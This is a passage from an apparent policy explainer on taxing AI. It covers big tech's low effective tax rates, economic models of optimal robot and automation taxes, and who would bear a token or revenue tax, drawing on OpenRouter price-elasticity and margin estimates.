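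The bias itself is harder to dispute. Zwick accepts that taxes on capital have fallen and trusts the paper's broad conclusions more than its exact numbers.

Taxing AI companies may not be a good way to correct the bias. A law firm that buys AI by the token has no machine to depreciate, so it deducts the cost in the year it pays, just as it deducts a paralegal's salary. The tax advantage goes first to the owner of the chips, and the law firm benefits only if the advantage lowers the price of tokens. A token tax could offset that lower price, but it would be more direct to remove the advantage, as Wyden and Warner propose for data centres. Congress could also cut taxes on work. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ, although it would weaken the idea that people earn their Social Security benefits by paying in.

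### Public support and small tax bills

Ramzanali argues that the public has already paid for much of AI through tax breaks and decades of government research funding, and that AI has "almost certainly" cost the government far more than it has contributed. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Alphabet each received more than $18 billion in tax breaks in 2025, while Amazon received $17.4 billion, Meta $13.7 billion and Nvidia $6.8 billion. Ramzanali quotes effective federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft, 3.6% for Meta and 7.9% for Alphabet, compared with the statutory rate of 21%.

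A "tax break" here seems to mean the gap between 21% of a company's US profits and the tax it paid. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% of their $315 billion in US profits, or about $15 billion. At 21% they would have paid about $66 billion, which is $51 billion more. This gap does not measure subsidies for AI, since the bank JPMorgan Chase, sixth on ITEP's list, received $8.3 billion in tax breaks, more than Nvidia.

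Much of the gap may also be temporary. York, of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, points out that companies now deduct more when they invest and will deduct less later. York expects corporate tax revenue to return to its earlier trend, relative to the tax rate, by the end of the decade. The Fiscal Times reports that corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. That drop is consistent with both York's account and ITEP's.

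A delayed tax bill still benefits a company because it works like an interest-free loan. A company that invests more every year can keep postponing part of its tax, and it never has to repay the research credit. The low rates are therefore a fair reason to reconsider how large technology companies are taxed, but a poor reason to tax AI revenue, since that tax would fall on loss-making developers and might miss Nvidia. If the concern is Amazon's 1.4% rate, Congress could limit the company's deductions or set a higher minimum tax on profits.

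### Knowledge that everyone helped to create

Developers train their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, code and images, often without paying for them. ITEP warns that a powerful few could profit from knowledge humanity accumulated over centuries. On this view, the public is an unpaid supplier and would deserve a share of AI's profits even if nobody lost a job. A tax that funds public benefits could be a practical substitute for paying each contributor, because nobody can work out how much a particular blog post or court judgment contributed to a model.

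But everyone uses inherited knowledge for free. Lawyers owe no royalties to the judges whose rulings they study, and reading the rulings doesn't use them up. Supporters can reply that one well-read lawyer competes with a few others, while a model could compete with much of the profession that wrote its training material. This reply is strong for translators or illustrators, whose own work may have helped train the models that replace them. It is weaker for a warehouse worker replaced by a robot, who can claim a share of inherited knowledge only as a member of the public.

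The argument also fails if developers pass a token tax on to their customers, because the public then pays extra to use its own knowledge. A transfer of shares to the public would take more directly from the companies' owners. Dynan and colleagues add that people may see income from publicly owned shares as earned, whereas a tax can look like redistribution. But there may be less rent to share than the argument suggests, because much training material is available to every developer and competition could already be passing some of its value to users through lower prices.

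### Insurance against an uncertain future

Nobody knows how far AI will change the economy, and some economists see this as a reason to act early. Korinek and Lockwood describe public stakes in AI companies as a kind of fiscal insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will return little, but fewer people should need help. If it transforms the economy, the public's holdings will grow too. For example, if a public fund owned 5% of a $100 billion company and the company's value rose tenfold, the stake would grow from $5 billion to $50 billion without another vote in Congress. Revenue from a percentage tax on profits would also grow with the industry.

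The US experience with Chinese imports shows the risk of waiting. Competition from those imports eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and much of the policy debate came after the damage was done. The third scenario in Dynan and colleagues' paper would affect about 3 million people at any given time. Dynan and colleagues also warn that if AI makes capital owners much richer, those owners may gain enough political power to block a later response. They suggest that Congress could start small, with limited help for displaced workers or modest purchases of shares, or pass measures that take effect automatically if unemployment or capital's share of income rises past a set level. The rising rates in Casar's bill work similarly.

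This insurance might not pay out when workers need it. If competition and free open-weight models pushed the price of AI close to its cost, law firms could replace paralegals cheaply while developers earned very little. A fund that held only developers' shares would then be small, because most of the gains would have gone to firms that use AI and to their customers. A token tax would still raise money, but probably from those customers. Shares in a wide range of companies, or a tax on all profits, would provide better insurance because they don't depend on guessing which companies will do well.

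### A broader tax instead

Gordon and Patel similarly think Congress should tax capital income more effectively, wherever it arises, instead of singling out AI. Their options include raising tax rates on corporate profits and capital gains, taxing wealth, and ending the rule that exempts an asset's past gains from tax when an heir receives it. They also mention a broad consumption tax, which would tax capital income when its owners spend it.

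One of their reasons is that the more a tax deters AI use, the less money it raises. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and developers raise their prices by the full amount of a 10% tax. If customers cut their use by 5%, the tax raises $9.5 billion but hardly slows AI. If they cut it by 30%, the tax slows AI considerably but raises only $7 billion. The government may also lose income and profit taxes if using less AI makes businesses less productive. It would recover some of this money from taxes on the pay of workers whom employers kept on, if those workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

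The drawbacks of an AI tax depend on its design. Gordon and Patel note that revenue from a tax on training compute would shrink as training became more efficient, and that a token tax would discourage productive uses of AI as well as wasteful ones. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage AI use, but such profits are hard to identify, and the tax may not raise much revenue for years. Gordon and Patel also fear that a narrow AI tax would give the false impression that Congress had dealt with the federal debt.

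Holtz-Eakin sees even less need for a new tax. He told Bloomberg Government that AI was simply another way to generate income and consumption, which governments already know how to tax. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, favours changes that would make sense however AI develops, including more reliance on consumption taxes and better unemployment insurance.

A broad tax on consumption would also fall on displaced workers, who must keep buying food and paying bills. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government can make such a tax progressive by taxing income minus savings, with higher rates for people who spend more. Higher taxes on capital would not fall directly on displaced workers, but Dynan and colleagues caution that these taxes would reduce saving and investment, especially if other countries kept their rates low.

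These objections make a broad tax less attractive, but they also apply to narrow taxes, since AI companies can raise prices or invest abroad too. The better argument for a narrow tax may be political. Congress passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025, so people who lose work to AI could wait a long time for a broad increase in taxes on capital.

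## Does economic theory support taxing AI that replaces workers?

Most tax economists start from the view that governments should tax what people consume, not the tools and materials businesses use to produce it. On that view, a law firm's AI should bear no special tax even if it replaces a paralegal. Several models of automation do support taxing machines that replace workers, but most of these taxes are small, and under some conditions the best policy is a subsidy.

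### The case against taxing business inputs

Almost every tax distorts people's choices. An income tax, for example, gives people a reason to work less. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government that has to use such taxes should still, under certain conditions, avoid distorting how firms produce things. Economists call this result the production efficiency theorem.

Suppose, for example, that an AI developer spends $60 on chips, electricity and staff time to check a batch of leases, and competition forces it to charge $60. A law firm can buy this service or pay a paralegal $75 to do the same work. It buys the AI service and, because it also has competitors, charges its clients $60.

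Suppose a law firm can have a task done by an AI service for $60 or by a paralegal for $75. A $20 tax on the AI service would raise its price to $80, so the firm would hire the paralegal and charge clients $75. The government would collect nothing, and the work would use $75 worth of labour when $60 worth of resources would have been enough. A $15 tax on the client's bill would work better. The firm would keep using AI, clients would still pay $75, and the government would have $15, which it could give to the paralegal. A $10 tax on the AI service would not change the firm's choice, but it would raise only as much as a $10 tax on the client's bill.

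This example assumes that the paralegal's time is worth $75 to some other employer. If the paralegal would otherwise be unemployed for a year, having a person check the leases costs society less than $75, and perhaps less than $60. Much of the argument for taxing AI depends on how common that situation becomes.

The theorem also assumes that the government can tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate. It could then compensate paralegals for their losses by taxing them less than lawyers, without affecting which tools the law firm uses. The theorem further assumes that the government taxes away all economic rent, unless competition has left none. Suppose the developer had no rivals and charged $74, just less than the paralegal charges. A $10 tax on the AI service would then come out of the developer's $14 of rent, because a higher price would lose the sale. If the government could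 not tax that rent directly, the tax on AI could be a useful substitute.

No government meets these conditions in full. Even so, the theorem means that anyone who wants to tax a business input has to show which condition fails and why taxing that input is a good remedy.

### A token tax for consumers only

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this reasoning to an economy that AI transforms in two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then bring in less relative to the size of the economy. In their model, the most that a government can raise from a tax on labour, as a share of output, is

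(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where 1 − α is the share of income that goes to workers and ε is the elasticity of labour supply, meaning how strongly hours of work respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 50% of output when workers receive two-thirds of all income, 29% when they receive a third, and less than 10% when they receive a tenth. Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption.

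They would therefore limit token taxes to consumer chatbots, where the tax falls on consumption. A token tax on business use would push firms towards more expensive ways of working, as in the lease example. Korinek and Lockwood object to taxes on computing power and robots for the same reason. In their shorter article, they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

This rule gives little support to token taxes such as Casar's and McMorrow's, which would cover business use. It also gives little reason to tax chatbots more heavily than other purchases, since Korinek and Lockwood think governments today should tax most consumer goods equally. A general sales tax that included chatbot subscriptions would be enough.

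In the second stage, AI systems own much of the economy's capital and reinvest most of what they produce in more chips, power plants and data centres. A consumption tax would miss this output because no person consumes it. Taxes on compute and robots, which were harmful in the first stage, then become the main way for people to get a share of the output. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. The tax rises to about 11% under a different assumption about how willing people are to wait for consumption. These rates are of little use for setting policy in 2026, when companies with human shareholders own the data centres.

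Korinek and Lockwood mainly study taxes as a way to raise money, but they accept an important exception to the first-stage rule: a tax on labour-replacing technology could also steer companies towards inventing tools that make workers more productive. They cite work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which finds that this steering can justify taxing business inputs when redistributing income is costly. It stops working once labour has lost most of its value. A token tax on businesses could therefore be a reasonable temporary way to slow automation, even if it is a poor source of revenue.

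### Helping workers whom the tax office cannot identify

Models of robot taxes usually assume that a government can't tax each kind of work at its own rate. Tax officials see how much people earn, but they can't easily tell whether someone with a low income has skills that have lost their value or earns a high hourly wage and works few hours.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models this problem with routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. "Robots" means any equipment or software with those two effects. Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour, or $800 for a 40-hour week, and non-routine workers earn $50 an hour. If the government gives generous support to everyone who earns $800 a week, some non-routine workers will cut their week to 16 hours to claim it, which limits how much the government can afford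 to give.

A robot tax helps by narrowing the pay gap between routine and non-routine workers before any income tax applies. In the simplest version of the model, routine workers earn exactly what it would cost, including tax, to have a robot do their work, so a 5% robot tax raises their pay by 5%, to $840 a week. Non-routine workers would earn slightly less per hour than before and would need to work about 17 hours to earn $840. They would be less tempted to cut their hours, so the government could be more generous to routine workers.

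The tax still makes production less efficient, but a small tax does little damage. A $1 tax on a robot deters only purchases that would have saved less than $1, while it raises the pay of every routine worker. As the rate rises, firms give up larger savings. This is why the optimal tax in models of this kind is often positive but rarely high.

In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. After that it is zero, because the routine workers who were too old to change occupation have retired. Younger people in the model choose their occupation knowing that robots are coming, so generous support for routine work would draw more of them into it. The best tax is also zero if robots take over every routine task, because there are then no routine workers whose pay it could raise.

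A government may find it hard to end the tax on schedule. In 2048 there would again be routine workers who had chosen that work years earlier, and Rebelo and colleagues note that the government would be tempted to keep taxing robots to help them. The researchers also disagree with Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace the income tax that displaced workers used to pay, because automation increases total tax revenue in their model.

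The same timetable may not suit AI. The tax expires because young people can train for non-routine work, but much of what AI now does is non-routine work, such as programming and legal research. If nobody can predict which occupations will be safe, there is less reason to withhold help for fear of attracting people into the wrong jobs, and the case for a tax could last longer.

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) finds, using a model fitted to the US economy, that the best tax on both robots and capital income is zero, because these taxes discourage too much investment over the long run. Nakatani and Miyamoto add that if machines can very easily replace unskilled workers, the government should raise the consumption tax and give the money to those workers. Their result conflicts less with the work of Rebelo and colleagues than it seems to, because Nakatani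 and Miyamoto compare economies that have finished adjusting to automation, and by then the robot tax in Rebelo and colleagues' model is also zero.

### Small taxes and smaller benefits

A robot tax can narrow some pay gaps while widening others. Uwe Thuemmel's model has three groups: professionals, routine workers and people in manual jobs that are hard to automate, such as cleaning. Routine workers typically earn less than professionals but more than manual workers. A robot tax that raises routine workers' pay therefore narrows the gap above them and widens the gap below, so the government may want to tax or subsidise robots, depending on which gap matters more.

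Thuemmel (2018) found that the optimal robot tax was positive but became negligible as robots got cheaper. The later version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023), finds that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax is best once they are cheap. The gains are small in both versions. In the later one, adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible improvement, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?*, Thuemmel advised against a robot tax because the benefits were negligible.

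Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid some of this sensitivity by assuming less about how firms divide tasks between people and machines. Their formula relies mainly on how much an additional robot changes wages at each level of the pay scale. If every wage changes by the same percentage, the best tax is zero, because the robot has not made pay more or less equal. Their evidence comes from a study of robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the study found one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%.

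The April 2022 draft of Costinot and Werning's paper estimates that the best tax on robots is between 3.78% and 6.42%. Dizikes, who covered the journal version for MIT's news office, reports a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off," which seems fair on either estimate.

The best tax rate may also fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising. Once an economy has many robots, adding one more has less effect on relative wages, so discouraging its use does less good. Casar's bill would instead raise rates as unemployment rises. In Costinot and Werning's framework, high inequality or unemployment would not by itself justify a higher tax on machines.

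All of these estimates are based on industrial robots or on routine jobs in general. An equivalent figure for AI would require evidence on how AI changes pay at every wage level. That figure could have the opposite sign, because AI would make wages more equal if it mainly lowered the pay of well-paid professionals.

### Why the best tax on AI might start below zero

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual. They assume that more traditional machinery raises cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, while more AI lowers it.

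Suppose a lawyer earns $60 an hour and an electrician $30. If AI pushes the lawyer's pay down to $50, the gap narrows and it becomes easier for the government to redistribute income to electricians. The best policy in the model is then to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. But if AI pushes the lawyer's pay down further, to $25, the electrician earns more than the lawyer, and more AI widens the gap. The government should then tax AI and subsidise traditional machinery and manual work. A universal basic income would not change either result, because it gives everyone the same amount and so leaves the pay gap unchanged.

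Growiec and colleagues say the case for a tax begins when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. But in their mathematics, it begins only when the government has to worry about manual workers cutting their hours to claim support intended for cognitive workers. This roughly means that manual workers have become the better-paid group, so a few lawyers retraining as electricians would not meet the condition. Such a reversal would be a much larger change than any displacement seen so far.

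The model has only two groups of workers, so it also cannot capture differences between workers in the same office. A paralegal and a senior partner both do cognitive work, but AI could replace one while making the other richer. They would then resemble the routine and non-routine workers in the robot models, which could justify a small tax well before lawyers earned less than electricians. Growiec and colleagues do not estimate a rate for the tax or the subsidy.

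*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is more favourable to taxing AI now. It finds that taxes on compute, robots and tokens would each reduce income inequality in the short run, at least before accounting for knock-on effects between different kinds of income. But such a tax could still be a bad idea if it reduced output more than other ways of achieving the same reduction in inequality.

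### Customers lost through layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue for taxing automation because each firm lays off more people than would be best for all the firms together. A firm that lays someone off keeps the whole saving in wages, but when that person spends less, the firm's rivals lose sales too. This argument does not depend on a concern for inequality.

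In one of their illustrative examples, scaled to a $100 wage, seven firms in an industry pay people $100 for a task that AI could do for $30, so replacing a worker saves $70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then reduces workers' income by $70 and the industry's sales by $35. The firm that made the layoff loses $5 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

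Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of integrating AI rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm stops when the next task would cost $65 to integrate, because $65 plus its own $5 of lost sales equals the $70 saving. By then it has automated 65% of its tasks. If the firms took account of the full $35 of lost sales, they would stop at 35%. Their profits per original job would then be about $6.10 higher than with no automation, compared with $1.60 at 65%.

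An agreement among the firms can't solve this, because each would earn more by breaking it. A tax on profits doesn't help either, since the choice that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest profit after tax. A universal basic income leaves the incentive unchanged because people receive it whether or not they have a job. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits both reduce the problem, but in the model they generally don't remove it.

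A tax on each automated task does, if it equals the sales that the layoff costs other firms. The formula is

λ(1 − η)w × (1 − 1/N),

where λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the industry, η is the share of lost pay that they recover, w is the wage and N is the number of firms. In the example it comes to $30. That would double the cost of using AI, which makes it a far larger tax than any of the robot models support.

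The size of this tax depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. Paralegals spend very little on legal services. If the share were 1%, the tax would be 60 cents. Businesses in other industries also lose sales when paralegals lose their pay, but a model of the whole economy has to include what everyone else spends too. The basic version assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when owners spend some of it there. The $30 that a firm pays for AI also becomes income for engineers, electricians and chip makers, who buy goods and services with it.

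Another weakness of the model is that its measure of welfare leaves out the benefit of lower prices. In the basic version, firms produce the same quantity whether people or AI do the work, so a fall in spending appears entirely as lower prices. Anyone who still has an income can then buy the same goods for less, but the paper measures welfare by adding up wages and profits in dollars. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar gap when they discuss more productive AI, which lets each dollar buy more.

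The result also relies on laid-off workers losing income. If they recovered all of it, there would be no reason for a tax, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses, which fits the research that Dynan and colleagues review. But better benefits could replace part of the tax. If laid-off workers recovered 75% of their pay, the minimum in Kelly's bill, the tax in the example would fall from $30 to about $11.

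Other objections weaken the argument less. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but firms still ignore the sales their rivals lose when they lay off workers, and new firms entering the market can make the problem worse. The argument is therefore most convincing when layoffs come much faster than new jobs and nothing else replaces the lost spending. Even then, the government could send money to people who lost their jobs, or the central bank could cut interest rates to encourage spending.

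### The assumptions that divide supporters from opponents

Supporters and opponents disagree most about whether the government can and will help displaced workers in other ways. Opponents compare an AI tax with a well-designed income tax and good unemployment insurance, and conclude that it would add little to them. Supporters often compare it with what Congress is likely to do otherwise, which may be nothing. Costinot and Werning give each side some support. They find that a large tax or subsidy on machines can make sense when income taxes are badly designed, but that the benefits are still very small and fixing the income tax may help much more.

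People also disagree about how easily workers can change jobs. If a displaced paralegal soon finds work at similar pay, an AI tax mostly raises costs. If older workers can't retrain and younger ones can't tell what to train for, the case for a tax is stronger and lasts longer. The right policy also depends on whether AI replaces clerks and enriches professionals or lowers professionals' pay. Those who favour a high tax generally have to assume something more, such as a large loss of spending that nobody else makes up. People on both sides could separately support correcting the tax code's existing bias towards machines.

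Even the models that support a tax justify a narrower one than most of the bills contain. The tax in those models falls on machines that replace people, whereas a token tax is the same whether a law firm uses AI to replace a paralegal or to help one work faster. The argument for the tax also depends on employers bearing it. In the robot models, competitive manufacturers sell robots at cost, so the buyer pays the full tax and has a reason to keep the worker. That reason weakens if AI developers absorb part of a token tax.

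## Who would bear a tax on AI tokens or AI revenue?

If developers sell AI at close to cost, customers would probably bear most of a tax on it. When margins are large, customers could bear from about 15% to 100% of a percentage tax, depending on how they respond as prices rise. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a token tax but lists how much of it would be passed on to customers among the questions that still need economic modelling.

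### When many sellers compete

Suppose many companies sell similar AI models, so none of them can set the market price alone, and the government charges sellers a small tax on each unit (say, a million tokens) they sell. For each dollar of tax, the price buyers pay per unit rises by ρ dollars, where ρ is called the pass-through, and the amount sellers keep per unit falls by 1 − ρ dollars.

Buyers respond to the higher price by purchasing less, in proportion to ρ times the elasticity of demand, ε_D. Sellers respond to lower receipts by supplying less, in proportion to (1 − ρ) times the elasticity of supply, ε_S. Purchases and sales have to fall by the same amount, so

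ε_D × ρ = ε_S × (1 − ρ), which gives ρ = ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D).

The side of the market that responds less to price bears more of the tax. If the elasticity of demand (ε_D, written as a positive number) is 1, buyers bear 80% of the tax when the elasticity of supply (ε_S) is 4, and 20% when it is 0.25.

The elasticity of supply for AI depends on what else sellers can do with their chips. If every chip is busy and has no other use, supply is fixed. Sellers would then bear the whole tax, because the price already matches demand to capacity and raising it would leave chips idle. But developers can use their chips to train new models or to serve customers in countries without the tax, which makes the supply of taxed AI more elastic. Over several years, investors can also build fewer data centres. Customers could therefore end up paying most of a tax that at first reduced sellers' profits.

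Buyers could even pay more than the full tax. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes strong economies of scale in producing tokens, up to the limits of capacity. If a tax reduced use enough to leave sellers at a less efficient scale, their cost per token would rise, and prices would have to cover that increase as well as the tax.

### When one or a few sellers set the price

A monopolist chooses its price by weighing a higher margin against lost sales. Suppose it can sell 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to provide. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of $60.

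With a 3% revenue tax, the seller keeps 97 cents of each dollar, so its profit becomes (0.97p − 20)(100 − p). It sets its price as if its unit cost had risen from $20 to 20/0.97, or about $20.62. The most profitable price is halfway between the unit cost and $100, the price at which nobody buys, so the price rises by half of the 62 cents, from $60 to about $60.31. The tax on each unit is about $1.81. Buyers pay 31 cents of it, about 17%, and the seller bears the other $1.50.

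Buyers bear all of the tax if demand instead has a constant elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1% price rise always cuts sales by about 2%. The monopolist's most profitable price is then twice its unit cost. That price is $40 without the tax and about $41.24 with it, and the increase equals the tax on each unit.

The seller still loses in the second example, because it sells about 6% fewer units. In both examples, its profit falls by about a dollar for each dollar the government collects. Buyers also lose about 17 cents per dollar of tax in the first example and just over a dollar in the second. When sellers have market power, a tax can cost buyers and sellers together considerably more than it raises.

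A seller with no running costs would not change its price in response to a 3% tax on revenue, because the price that brings in the most revenue also maximizes the 97% it keeps. Traditional software comes close to this, since another copy costs almost nothing. But every AI answer uses chips and electricity, and the developer has to recover that cost from its after-tax revenue, which gives it a reason to charge more.

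The economists Glen Weyl and Michal Fabinger published a general formula in 2013 that covers competition, monopoly and the cases in between. If unit cost is constant and the tax doesn't change how fiercely sellers compete, their formula reduces to

ρ = 1 / (1 + θk).

Here ρ is the pass-through of a $1 rise in unit cost, and θ measures market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. The shape of demand determines k. When demand is a straight line, as in the first example, k is 1, so a monopolist passes on half of a cost increase. When demand has a constant elasticity of ε, k is −1/ε, so at an elasticity of 2 a monopolist passes on twice the cost increase.

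A revenue tax affects prices by raising the effective unit cost, so buyers' share of a small revenue tax is roughly ρ times the ratio of unit cost to price. That share is 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%, in the first example and 2 × 1/2, or 100%, in the second.

With straight-line demand, buyers bear more of the tax when there is more competition. The table uses the same demand and $20 cost as the first example but varies the number of identical sellers. Each seller decides how much to sell given what its rivals are selling.

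| Sellers | Price without tax | Price with 3% revenue tax | Buyers' share of revenue tax | Buyers' share of a fixed tax per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $60.31 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | $40.00 | $40.46 | 38% | 75% |
| 10 | $27.27 | $27.84 | 67% | 91% |
| Very many | $20.00 | $20.62 | 100% | 100% |

If a developer's margin on inference is 70%, as SemiAnalysis reported for Anthropic, its unit cost is 30% of its price. If the developer is a monopolist facing linear demand, its customers would bear about 15% of a small revenue tax. If demand instead has constant elasticity, they would bear all of it, regardless of the developer's margin or number of rivals.

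Either shape is plausible for AI. If many customers would switch to an open-weight model or hire a paralegal once the price passed a certain point, demand would become more elastic as prices rose, and developers would have to absorb much of the tax. But a price rise might first drive away hobbyists, leaving companies that have built a model into their products. These customers would be no more sensitive to price than before, and perhaps less, so developers could pass on most or all of the tax.

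Customers in the same market can also bear different shares of a tax. In *Pass-Through with Price Dispersion*, Albrecht and Whitmeyer (2026) study markets in which buyers compare different numbers of sellers, so prices vary even for identical goods. They cite research on German and French fuel markets, where tax changes affected the lowest prices, which informed drivers pay, more than the average price, which uninformed drivers pay. Something similar could happen with AI, because a customer who always finds the cheapest seller pays a price close to cost, which leaves the seller little margin to absorb a tax.

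### A fixed charge per token

When sellers have market power, fixed taxes fall more heavily on buyers than revenue taxes do, as the last column of the table shows. A seller that raises its price by $1 owes 3 cents more under a 3% revenue tax but nothing more under a fixed tax per token, so it gains less from raising its price under the revenue tax.

If developers pass it on in full, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add about 3% to the price of a $15 model and 100% to the price of a 50-cent model. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) collected prices for the paid models sold on a large marketplace between February 2024 and October 2026. The median price was 76 cents per million tokens, a tenth of the observations were at or below 13 cents, and a tenth were at or above $6. The same tax would add about two-thirds to the median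 price, nearly 400% at 13 cents and about 8% at $6.

As prices fall, a fixed tax becomes a larger share of the price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. If that continued, work that needs a $15 model today could be done by one costing about $4.35 in a year, $1.26 in two years and 37 cents in three. The 50-cent tax would rise from 3% of the price to about 11%, 40% and 137%. The share would rise more slowly for the average customer, because many people move to better models instead of paying less for the same quality. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year.

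Developers also charge different prices for different kinds of token. They give deep discounts on text that a customer sends repeatedly and the developer has stored, such as the instructions at the start of every request. If stored text cost 50 cents per million tokens and new text cost $5, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would double the price of stored text and raise the price of new text by 10%. The tax would fall heavily on software that resends a long document to the model at every step.

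*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects more fundamentally to taxing tokens, arguing that a token is an accounting unit inside the industry and does not measure value. In its simulation, lasting profit comes from owning the model and the brand. This is a good argument against a fixed charge per token, like Mark Cuban's. It is weaker against a tax on the value of tokens, like the first part of Casar's bill, because that tax would usually be higher on an expensive model's output.

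### How much buyers respond to AI prices

The best evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them easily. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter data to compare companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host gets more traffic than another. In their preferred estimate, a 1% higher price reduced a host's traffic by 1.11%.

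This elasticity measures how readily customers switch between hosts, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those switches automatically. If a tax raised every host's price, customers would have much less reason to switch. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect demand in the whole market to be substantially less elastic than their estimate. They also caution that the estimate covers only the short run. Companies may take a year or more to decide how much to rely on AI, so a lasting price increase could reduce use by more than a brief one.

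*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at New York University, studies switching between models. It groups 53 models into 20 products by company and quality tier because the prices of individual models hardly changed. The average elasticity was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller total market, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain.

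Lisk's finding about open-weight models is more robust. If one proprietary product became 10% more expensive, use of each large proprietary rival would rise by about 1.3%, while use of each large open-weight product would rise by less than 0.1%. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90% less than proprietary ones with similar test scores, but usually get less than a third of the traffic. Customers who already pay ten times as much for a proprietary model seem unlikely to switch to an open-weight one because of a 3% tax.

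Zhang and colleagues have the most recent data and the widest range of estimates. They found an elasticity of about 0.7 when they compared models with different prices. When they looked at what happened after a developer changed a model's price, they found about 0.9, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 1.5. They also estimated from profit margins how sensitive customers are to price, and got figures of up to about 2.

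An elasticity below 1 is puzzling because it would mean that a developer could raise its price, collect more revenue and spend less on computing. A company maximizing immediate profit would already have done so. One explanation is that the lower estimates are wrong because expensive models have advantages that the data don't capture. Another is that developers are holding prices down to win customers. If so, they could raise prices without a tax, and a tax might only affect when they do.

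Zhang and colleagues also describe OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and quality, since few are large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use consumer apps. A typical business is probably less sensitive. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud relied on a single model in any given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found heavy use of AI for technology questions even though these questions cost far more than any other category.

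If demand for AI as a whole had an elasticity of 0.5 and supply had an elasticity of 4, customers would bear 89% of a tax in a competitive market. The estimates are less helpful for a market with a few powerful sellers. Both Lisk and Zhang et al. use models in which the elasticity of demand stays nearly constant for a product with a small market share. That assumption by itself implies that developers would pass on close to 100% of a revenue tax, so the data do not test whether they would.

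### Prices, margins and market shares in 2026

In 2026, some AI sellers have large margins and others have almost none. Zhang and colleagues estimated margins for developers of open-weight models by comparing each developer's price with the lowest price another company charged for the same model, which is a rough measure of cost. The median margin was 73%. Margins ranged from 83% for Alibaba to zero for Cohere, with Mistral at 66%, Moonshot at 19% and DeepSeek at 10%. Alibaba could afford to absorb a 3% revenue tax. Absorbing the same tax would take nearly a third of DeepSeek's margin and make Cohere lose money on each sale.

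Sales are concentrated in a few models. In a typical week on OpenRouter, the ten best-selling models accounted for 88% of customer spending, and in early 2026 only three developers each had a share above 5%. This gives developers some power over prices, but they don't keep their positions for long. A leading model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks, mostly because rivals release something better.

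This rapid turnover affects how soon customers would bear a tax. Developers seldom change a model's price after release, so a new revenue tax would at first come mostly out of their margins. They could then include it in the price of the next model. Since new models quickly account for most of the revenue, the shift to customers might take months instead of years. It would also be hard to observe, because the new model would differ from the old one in quality as well as price.

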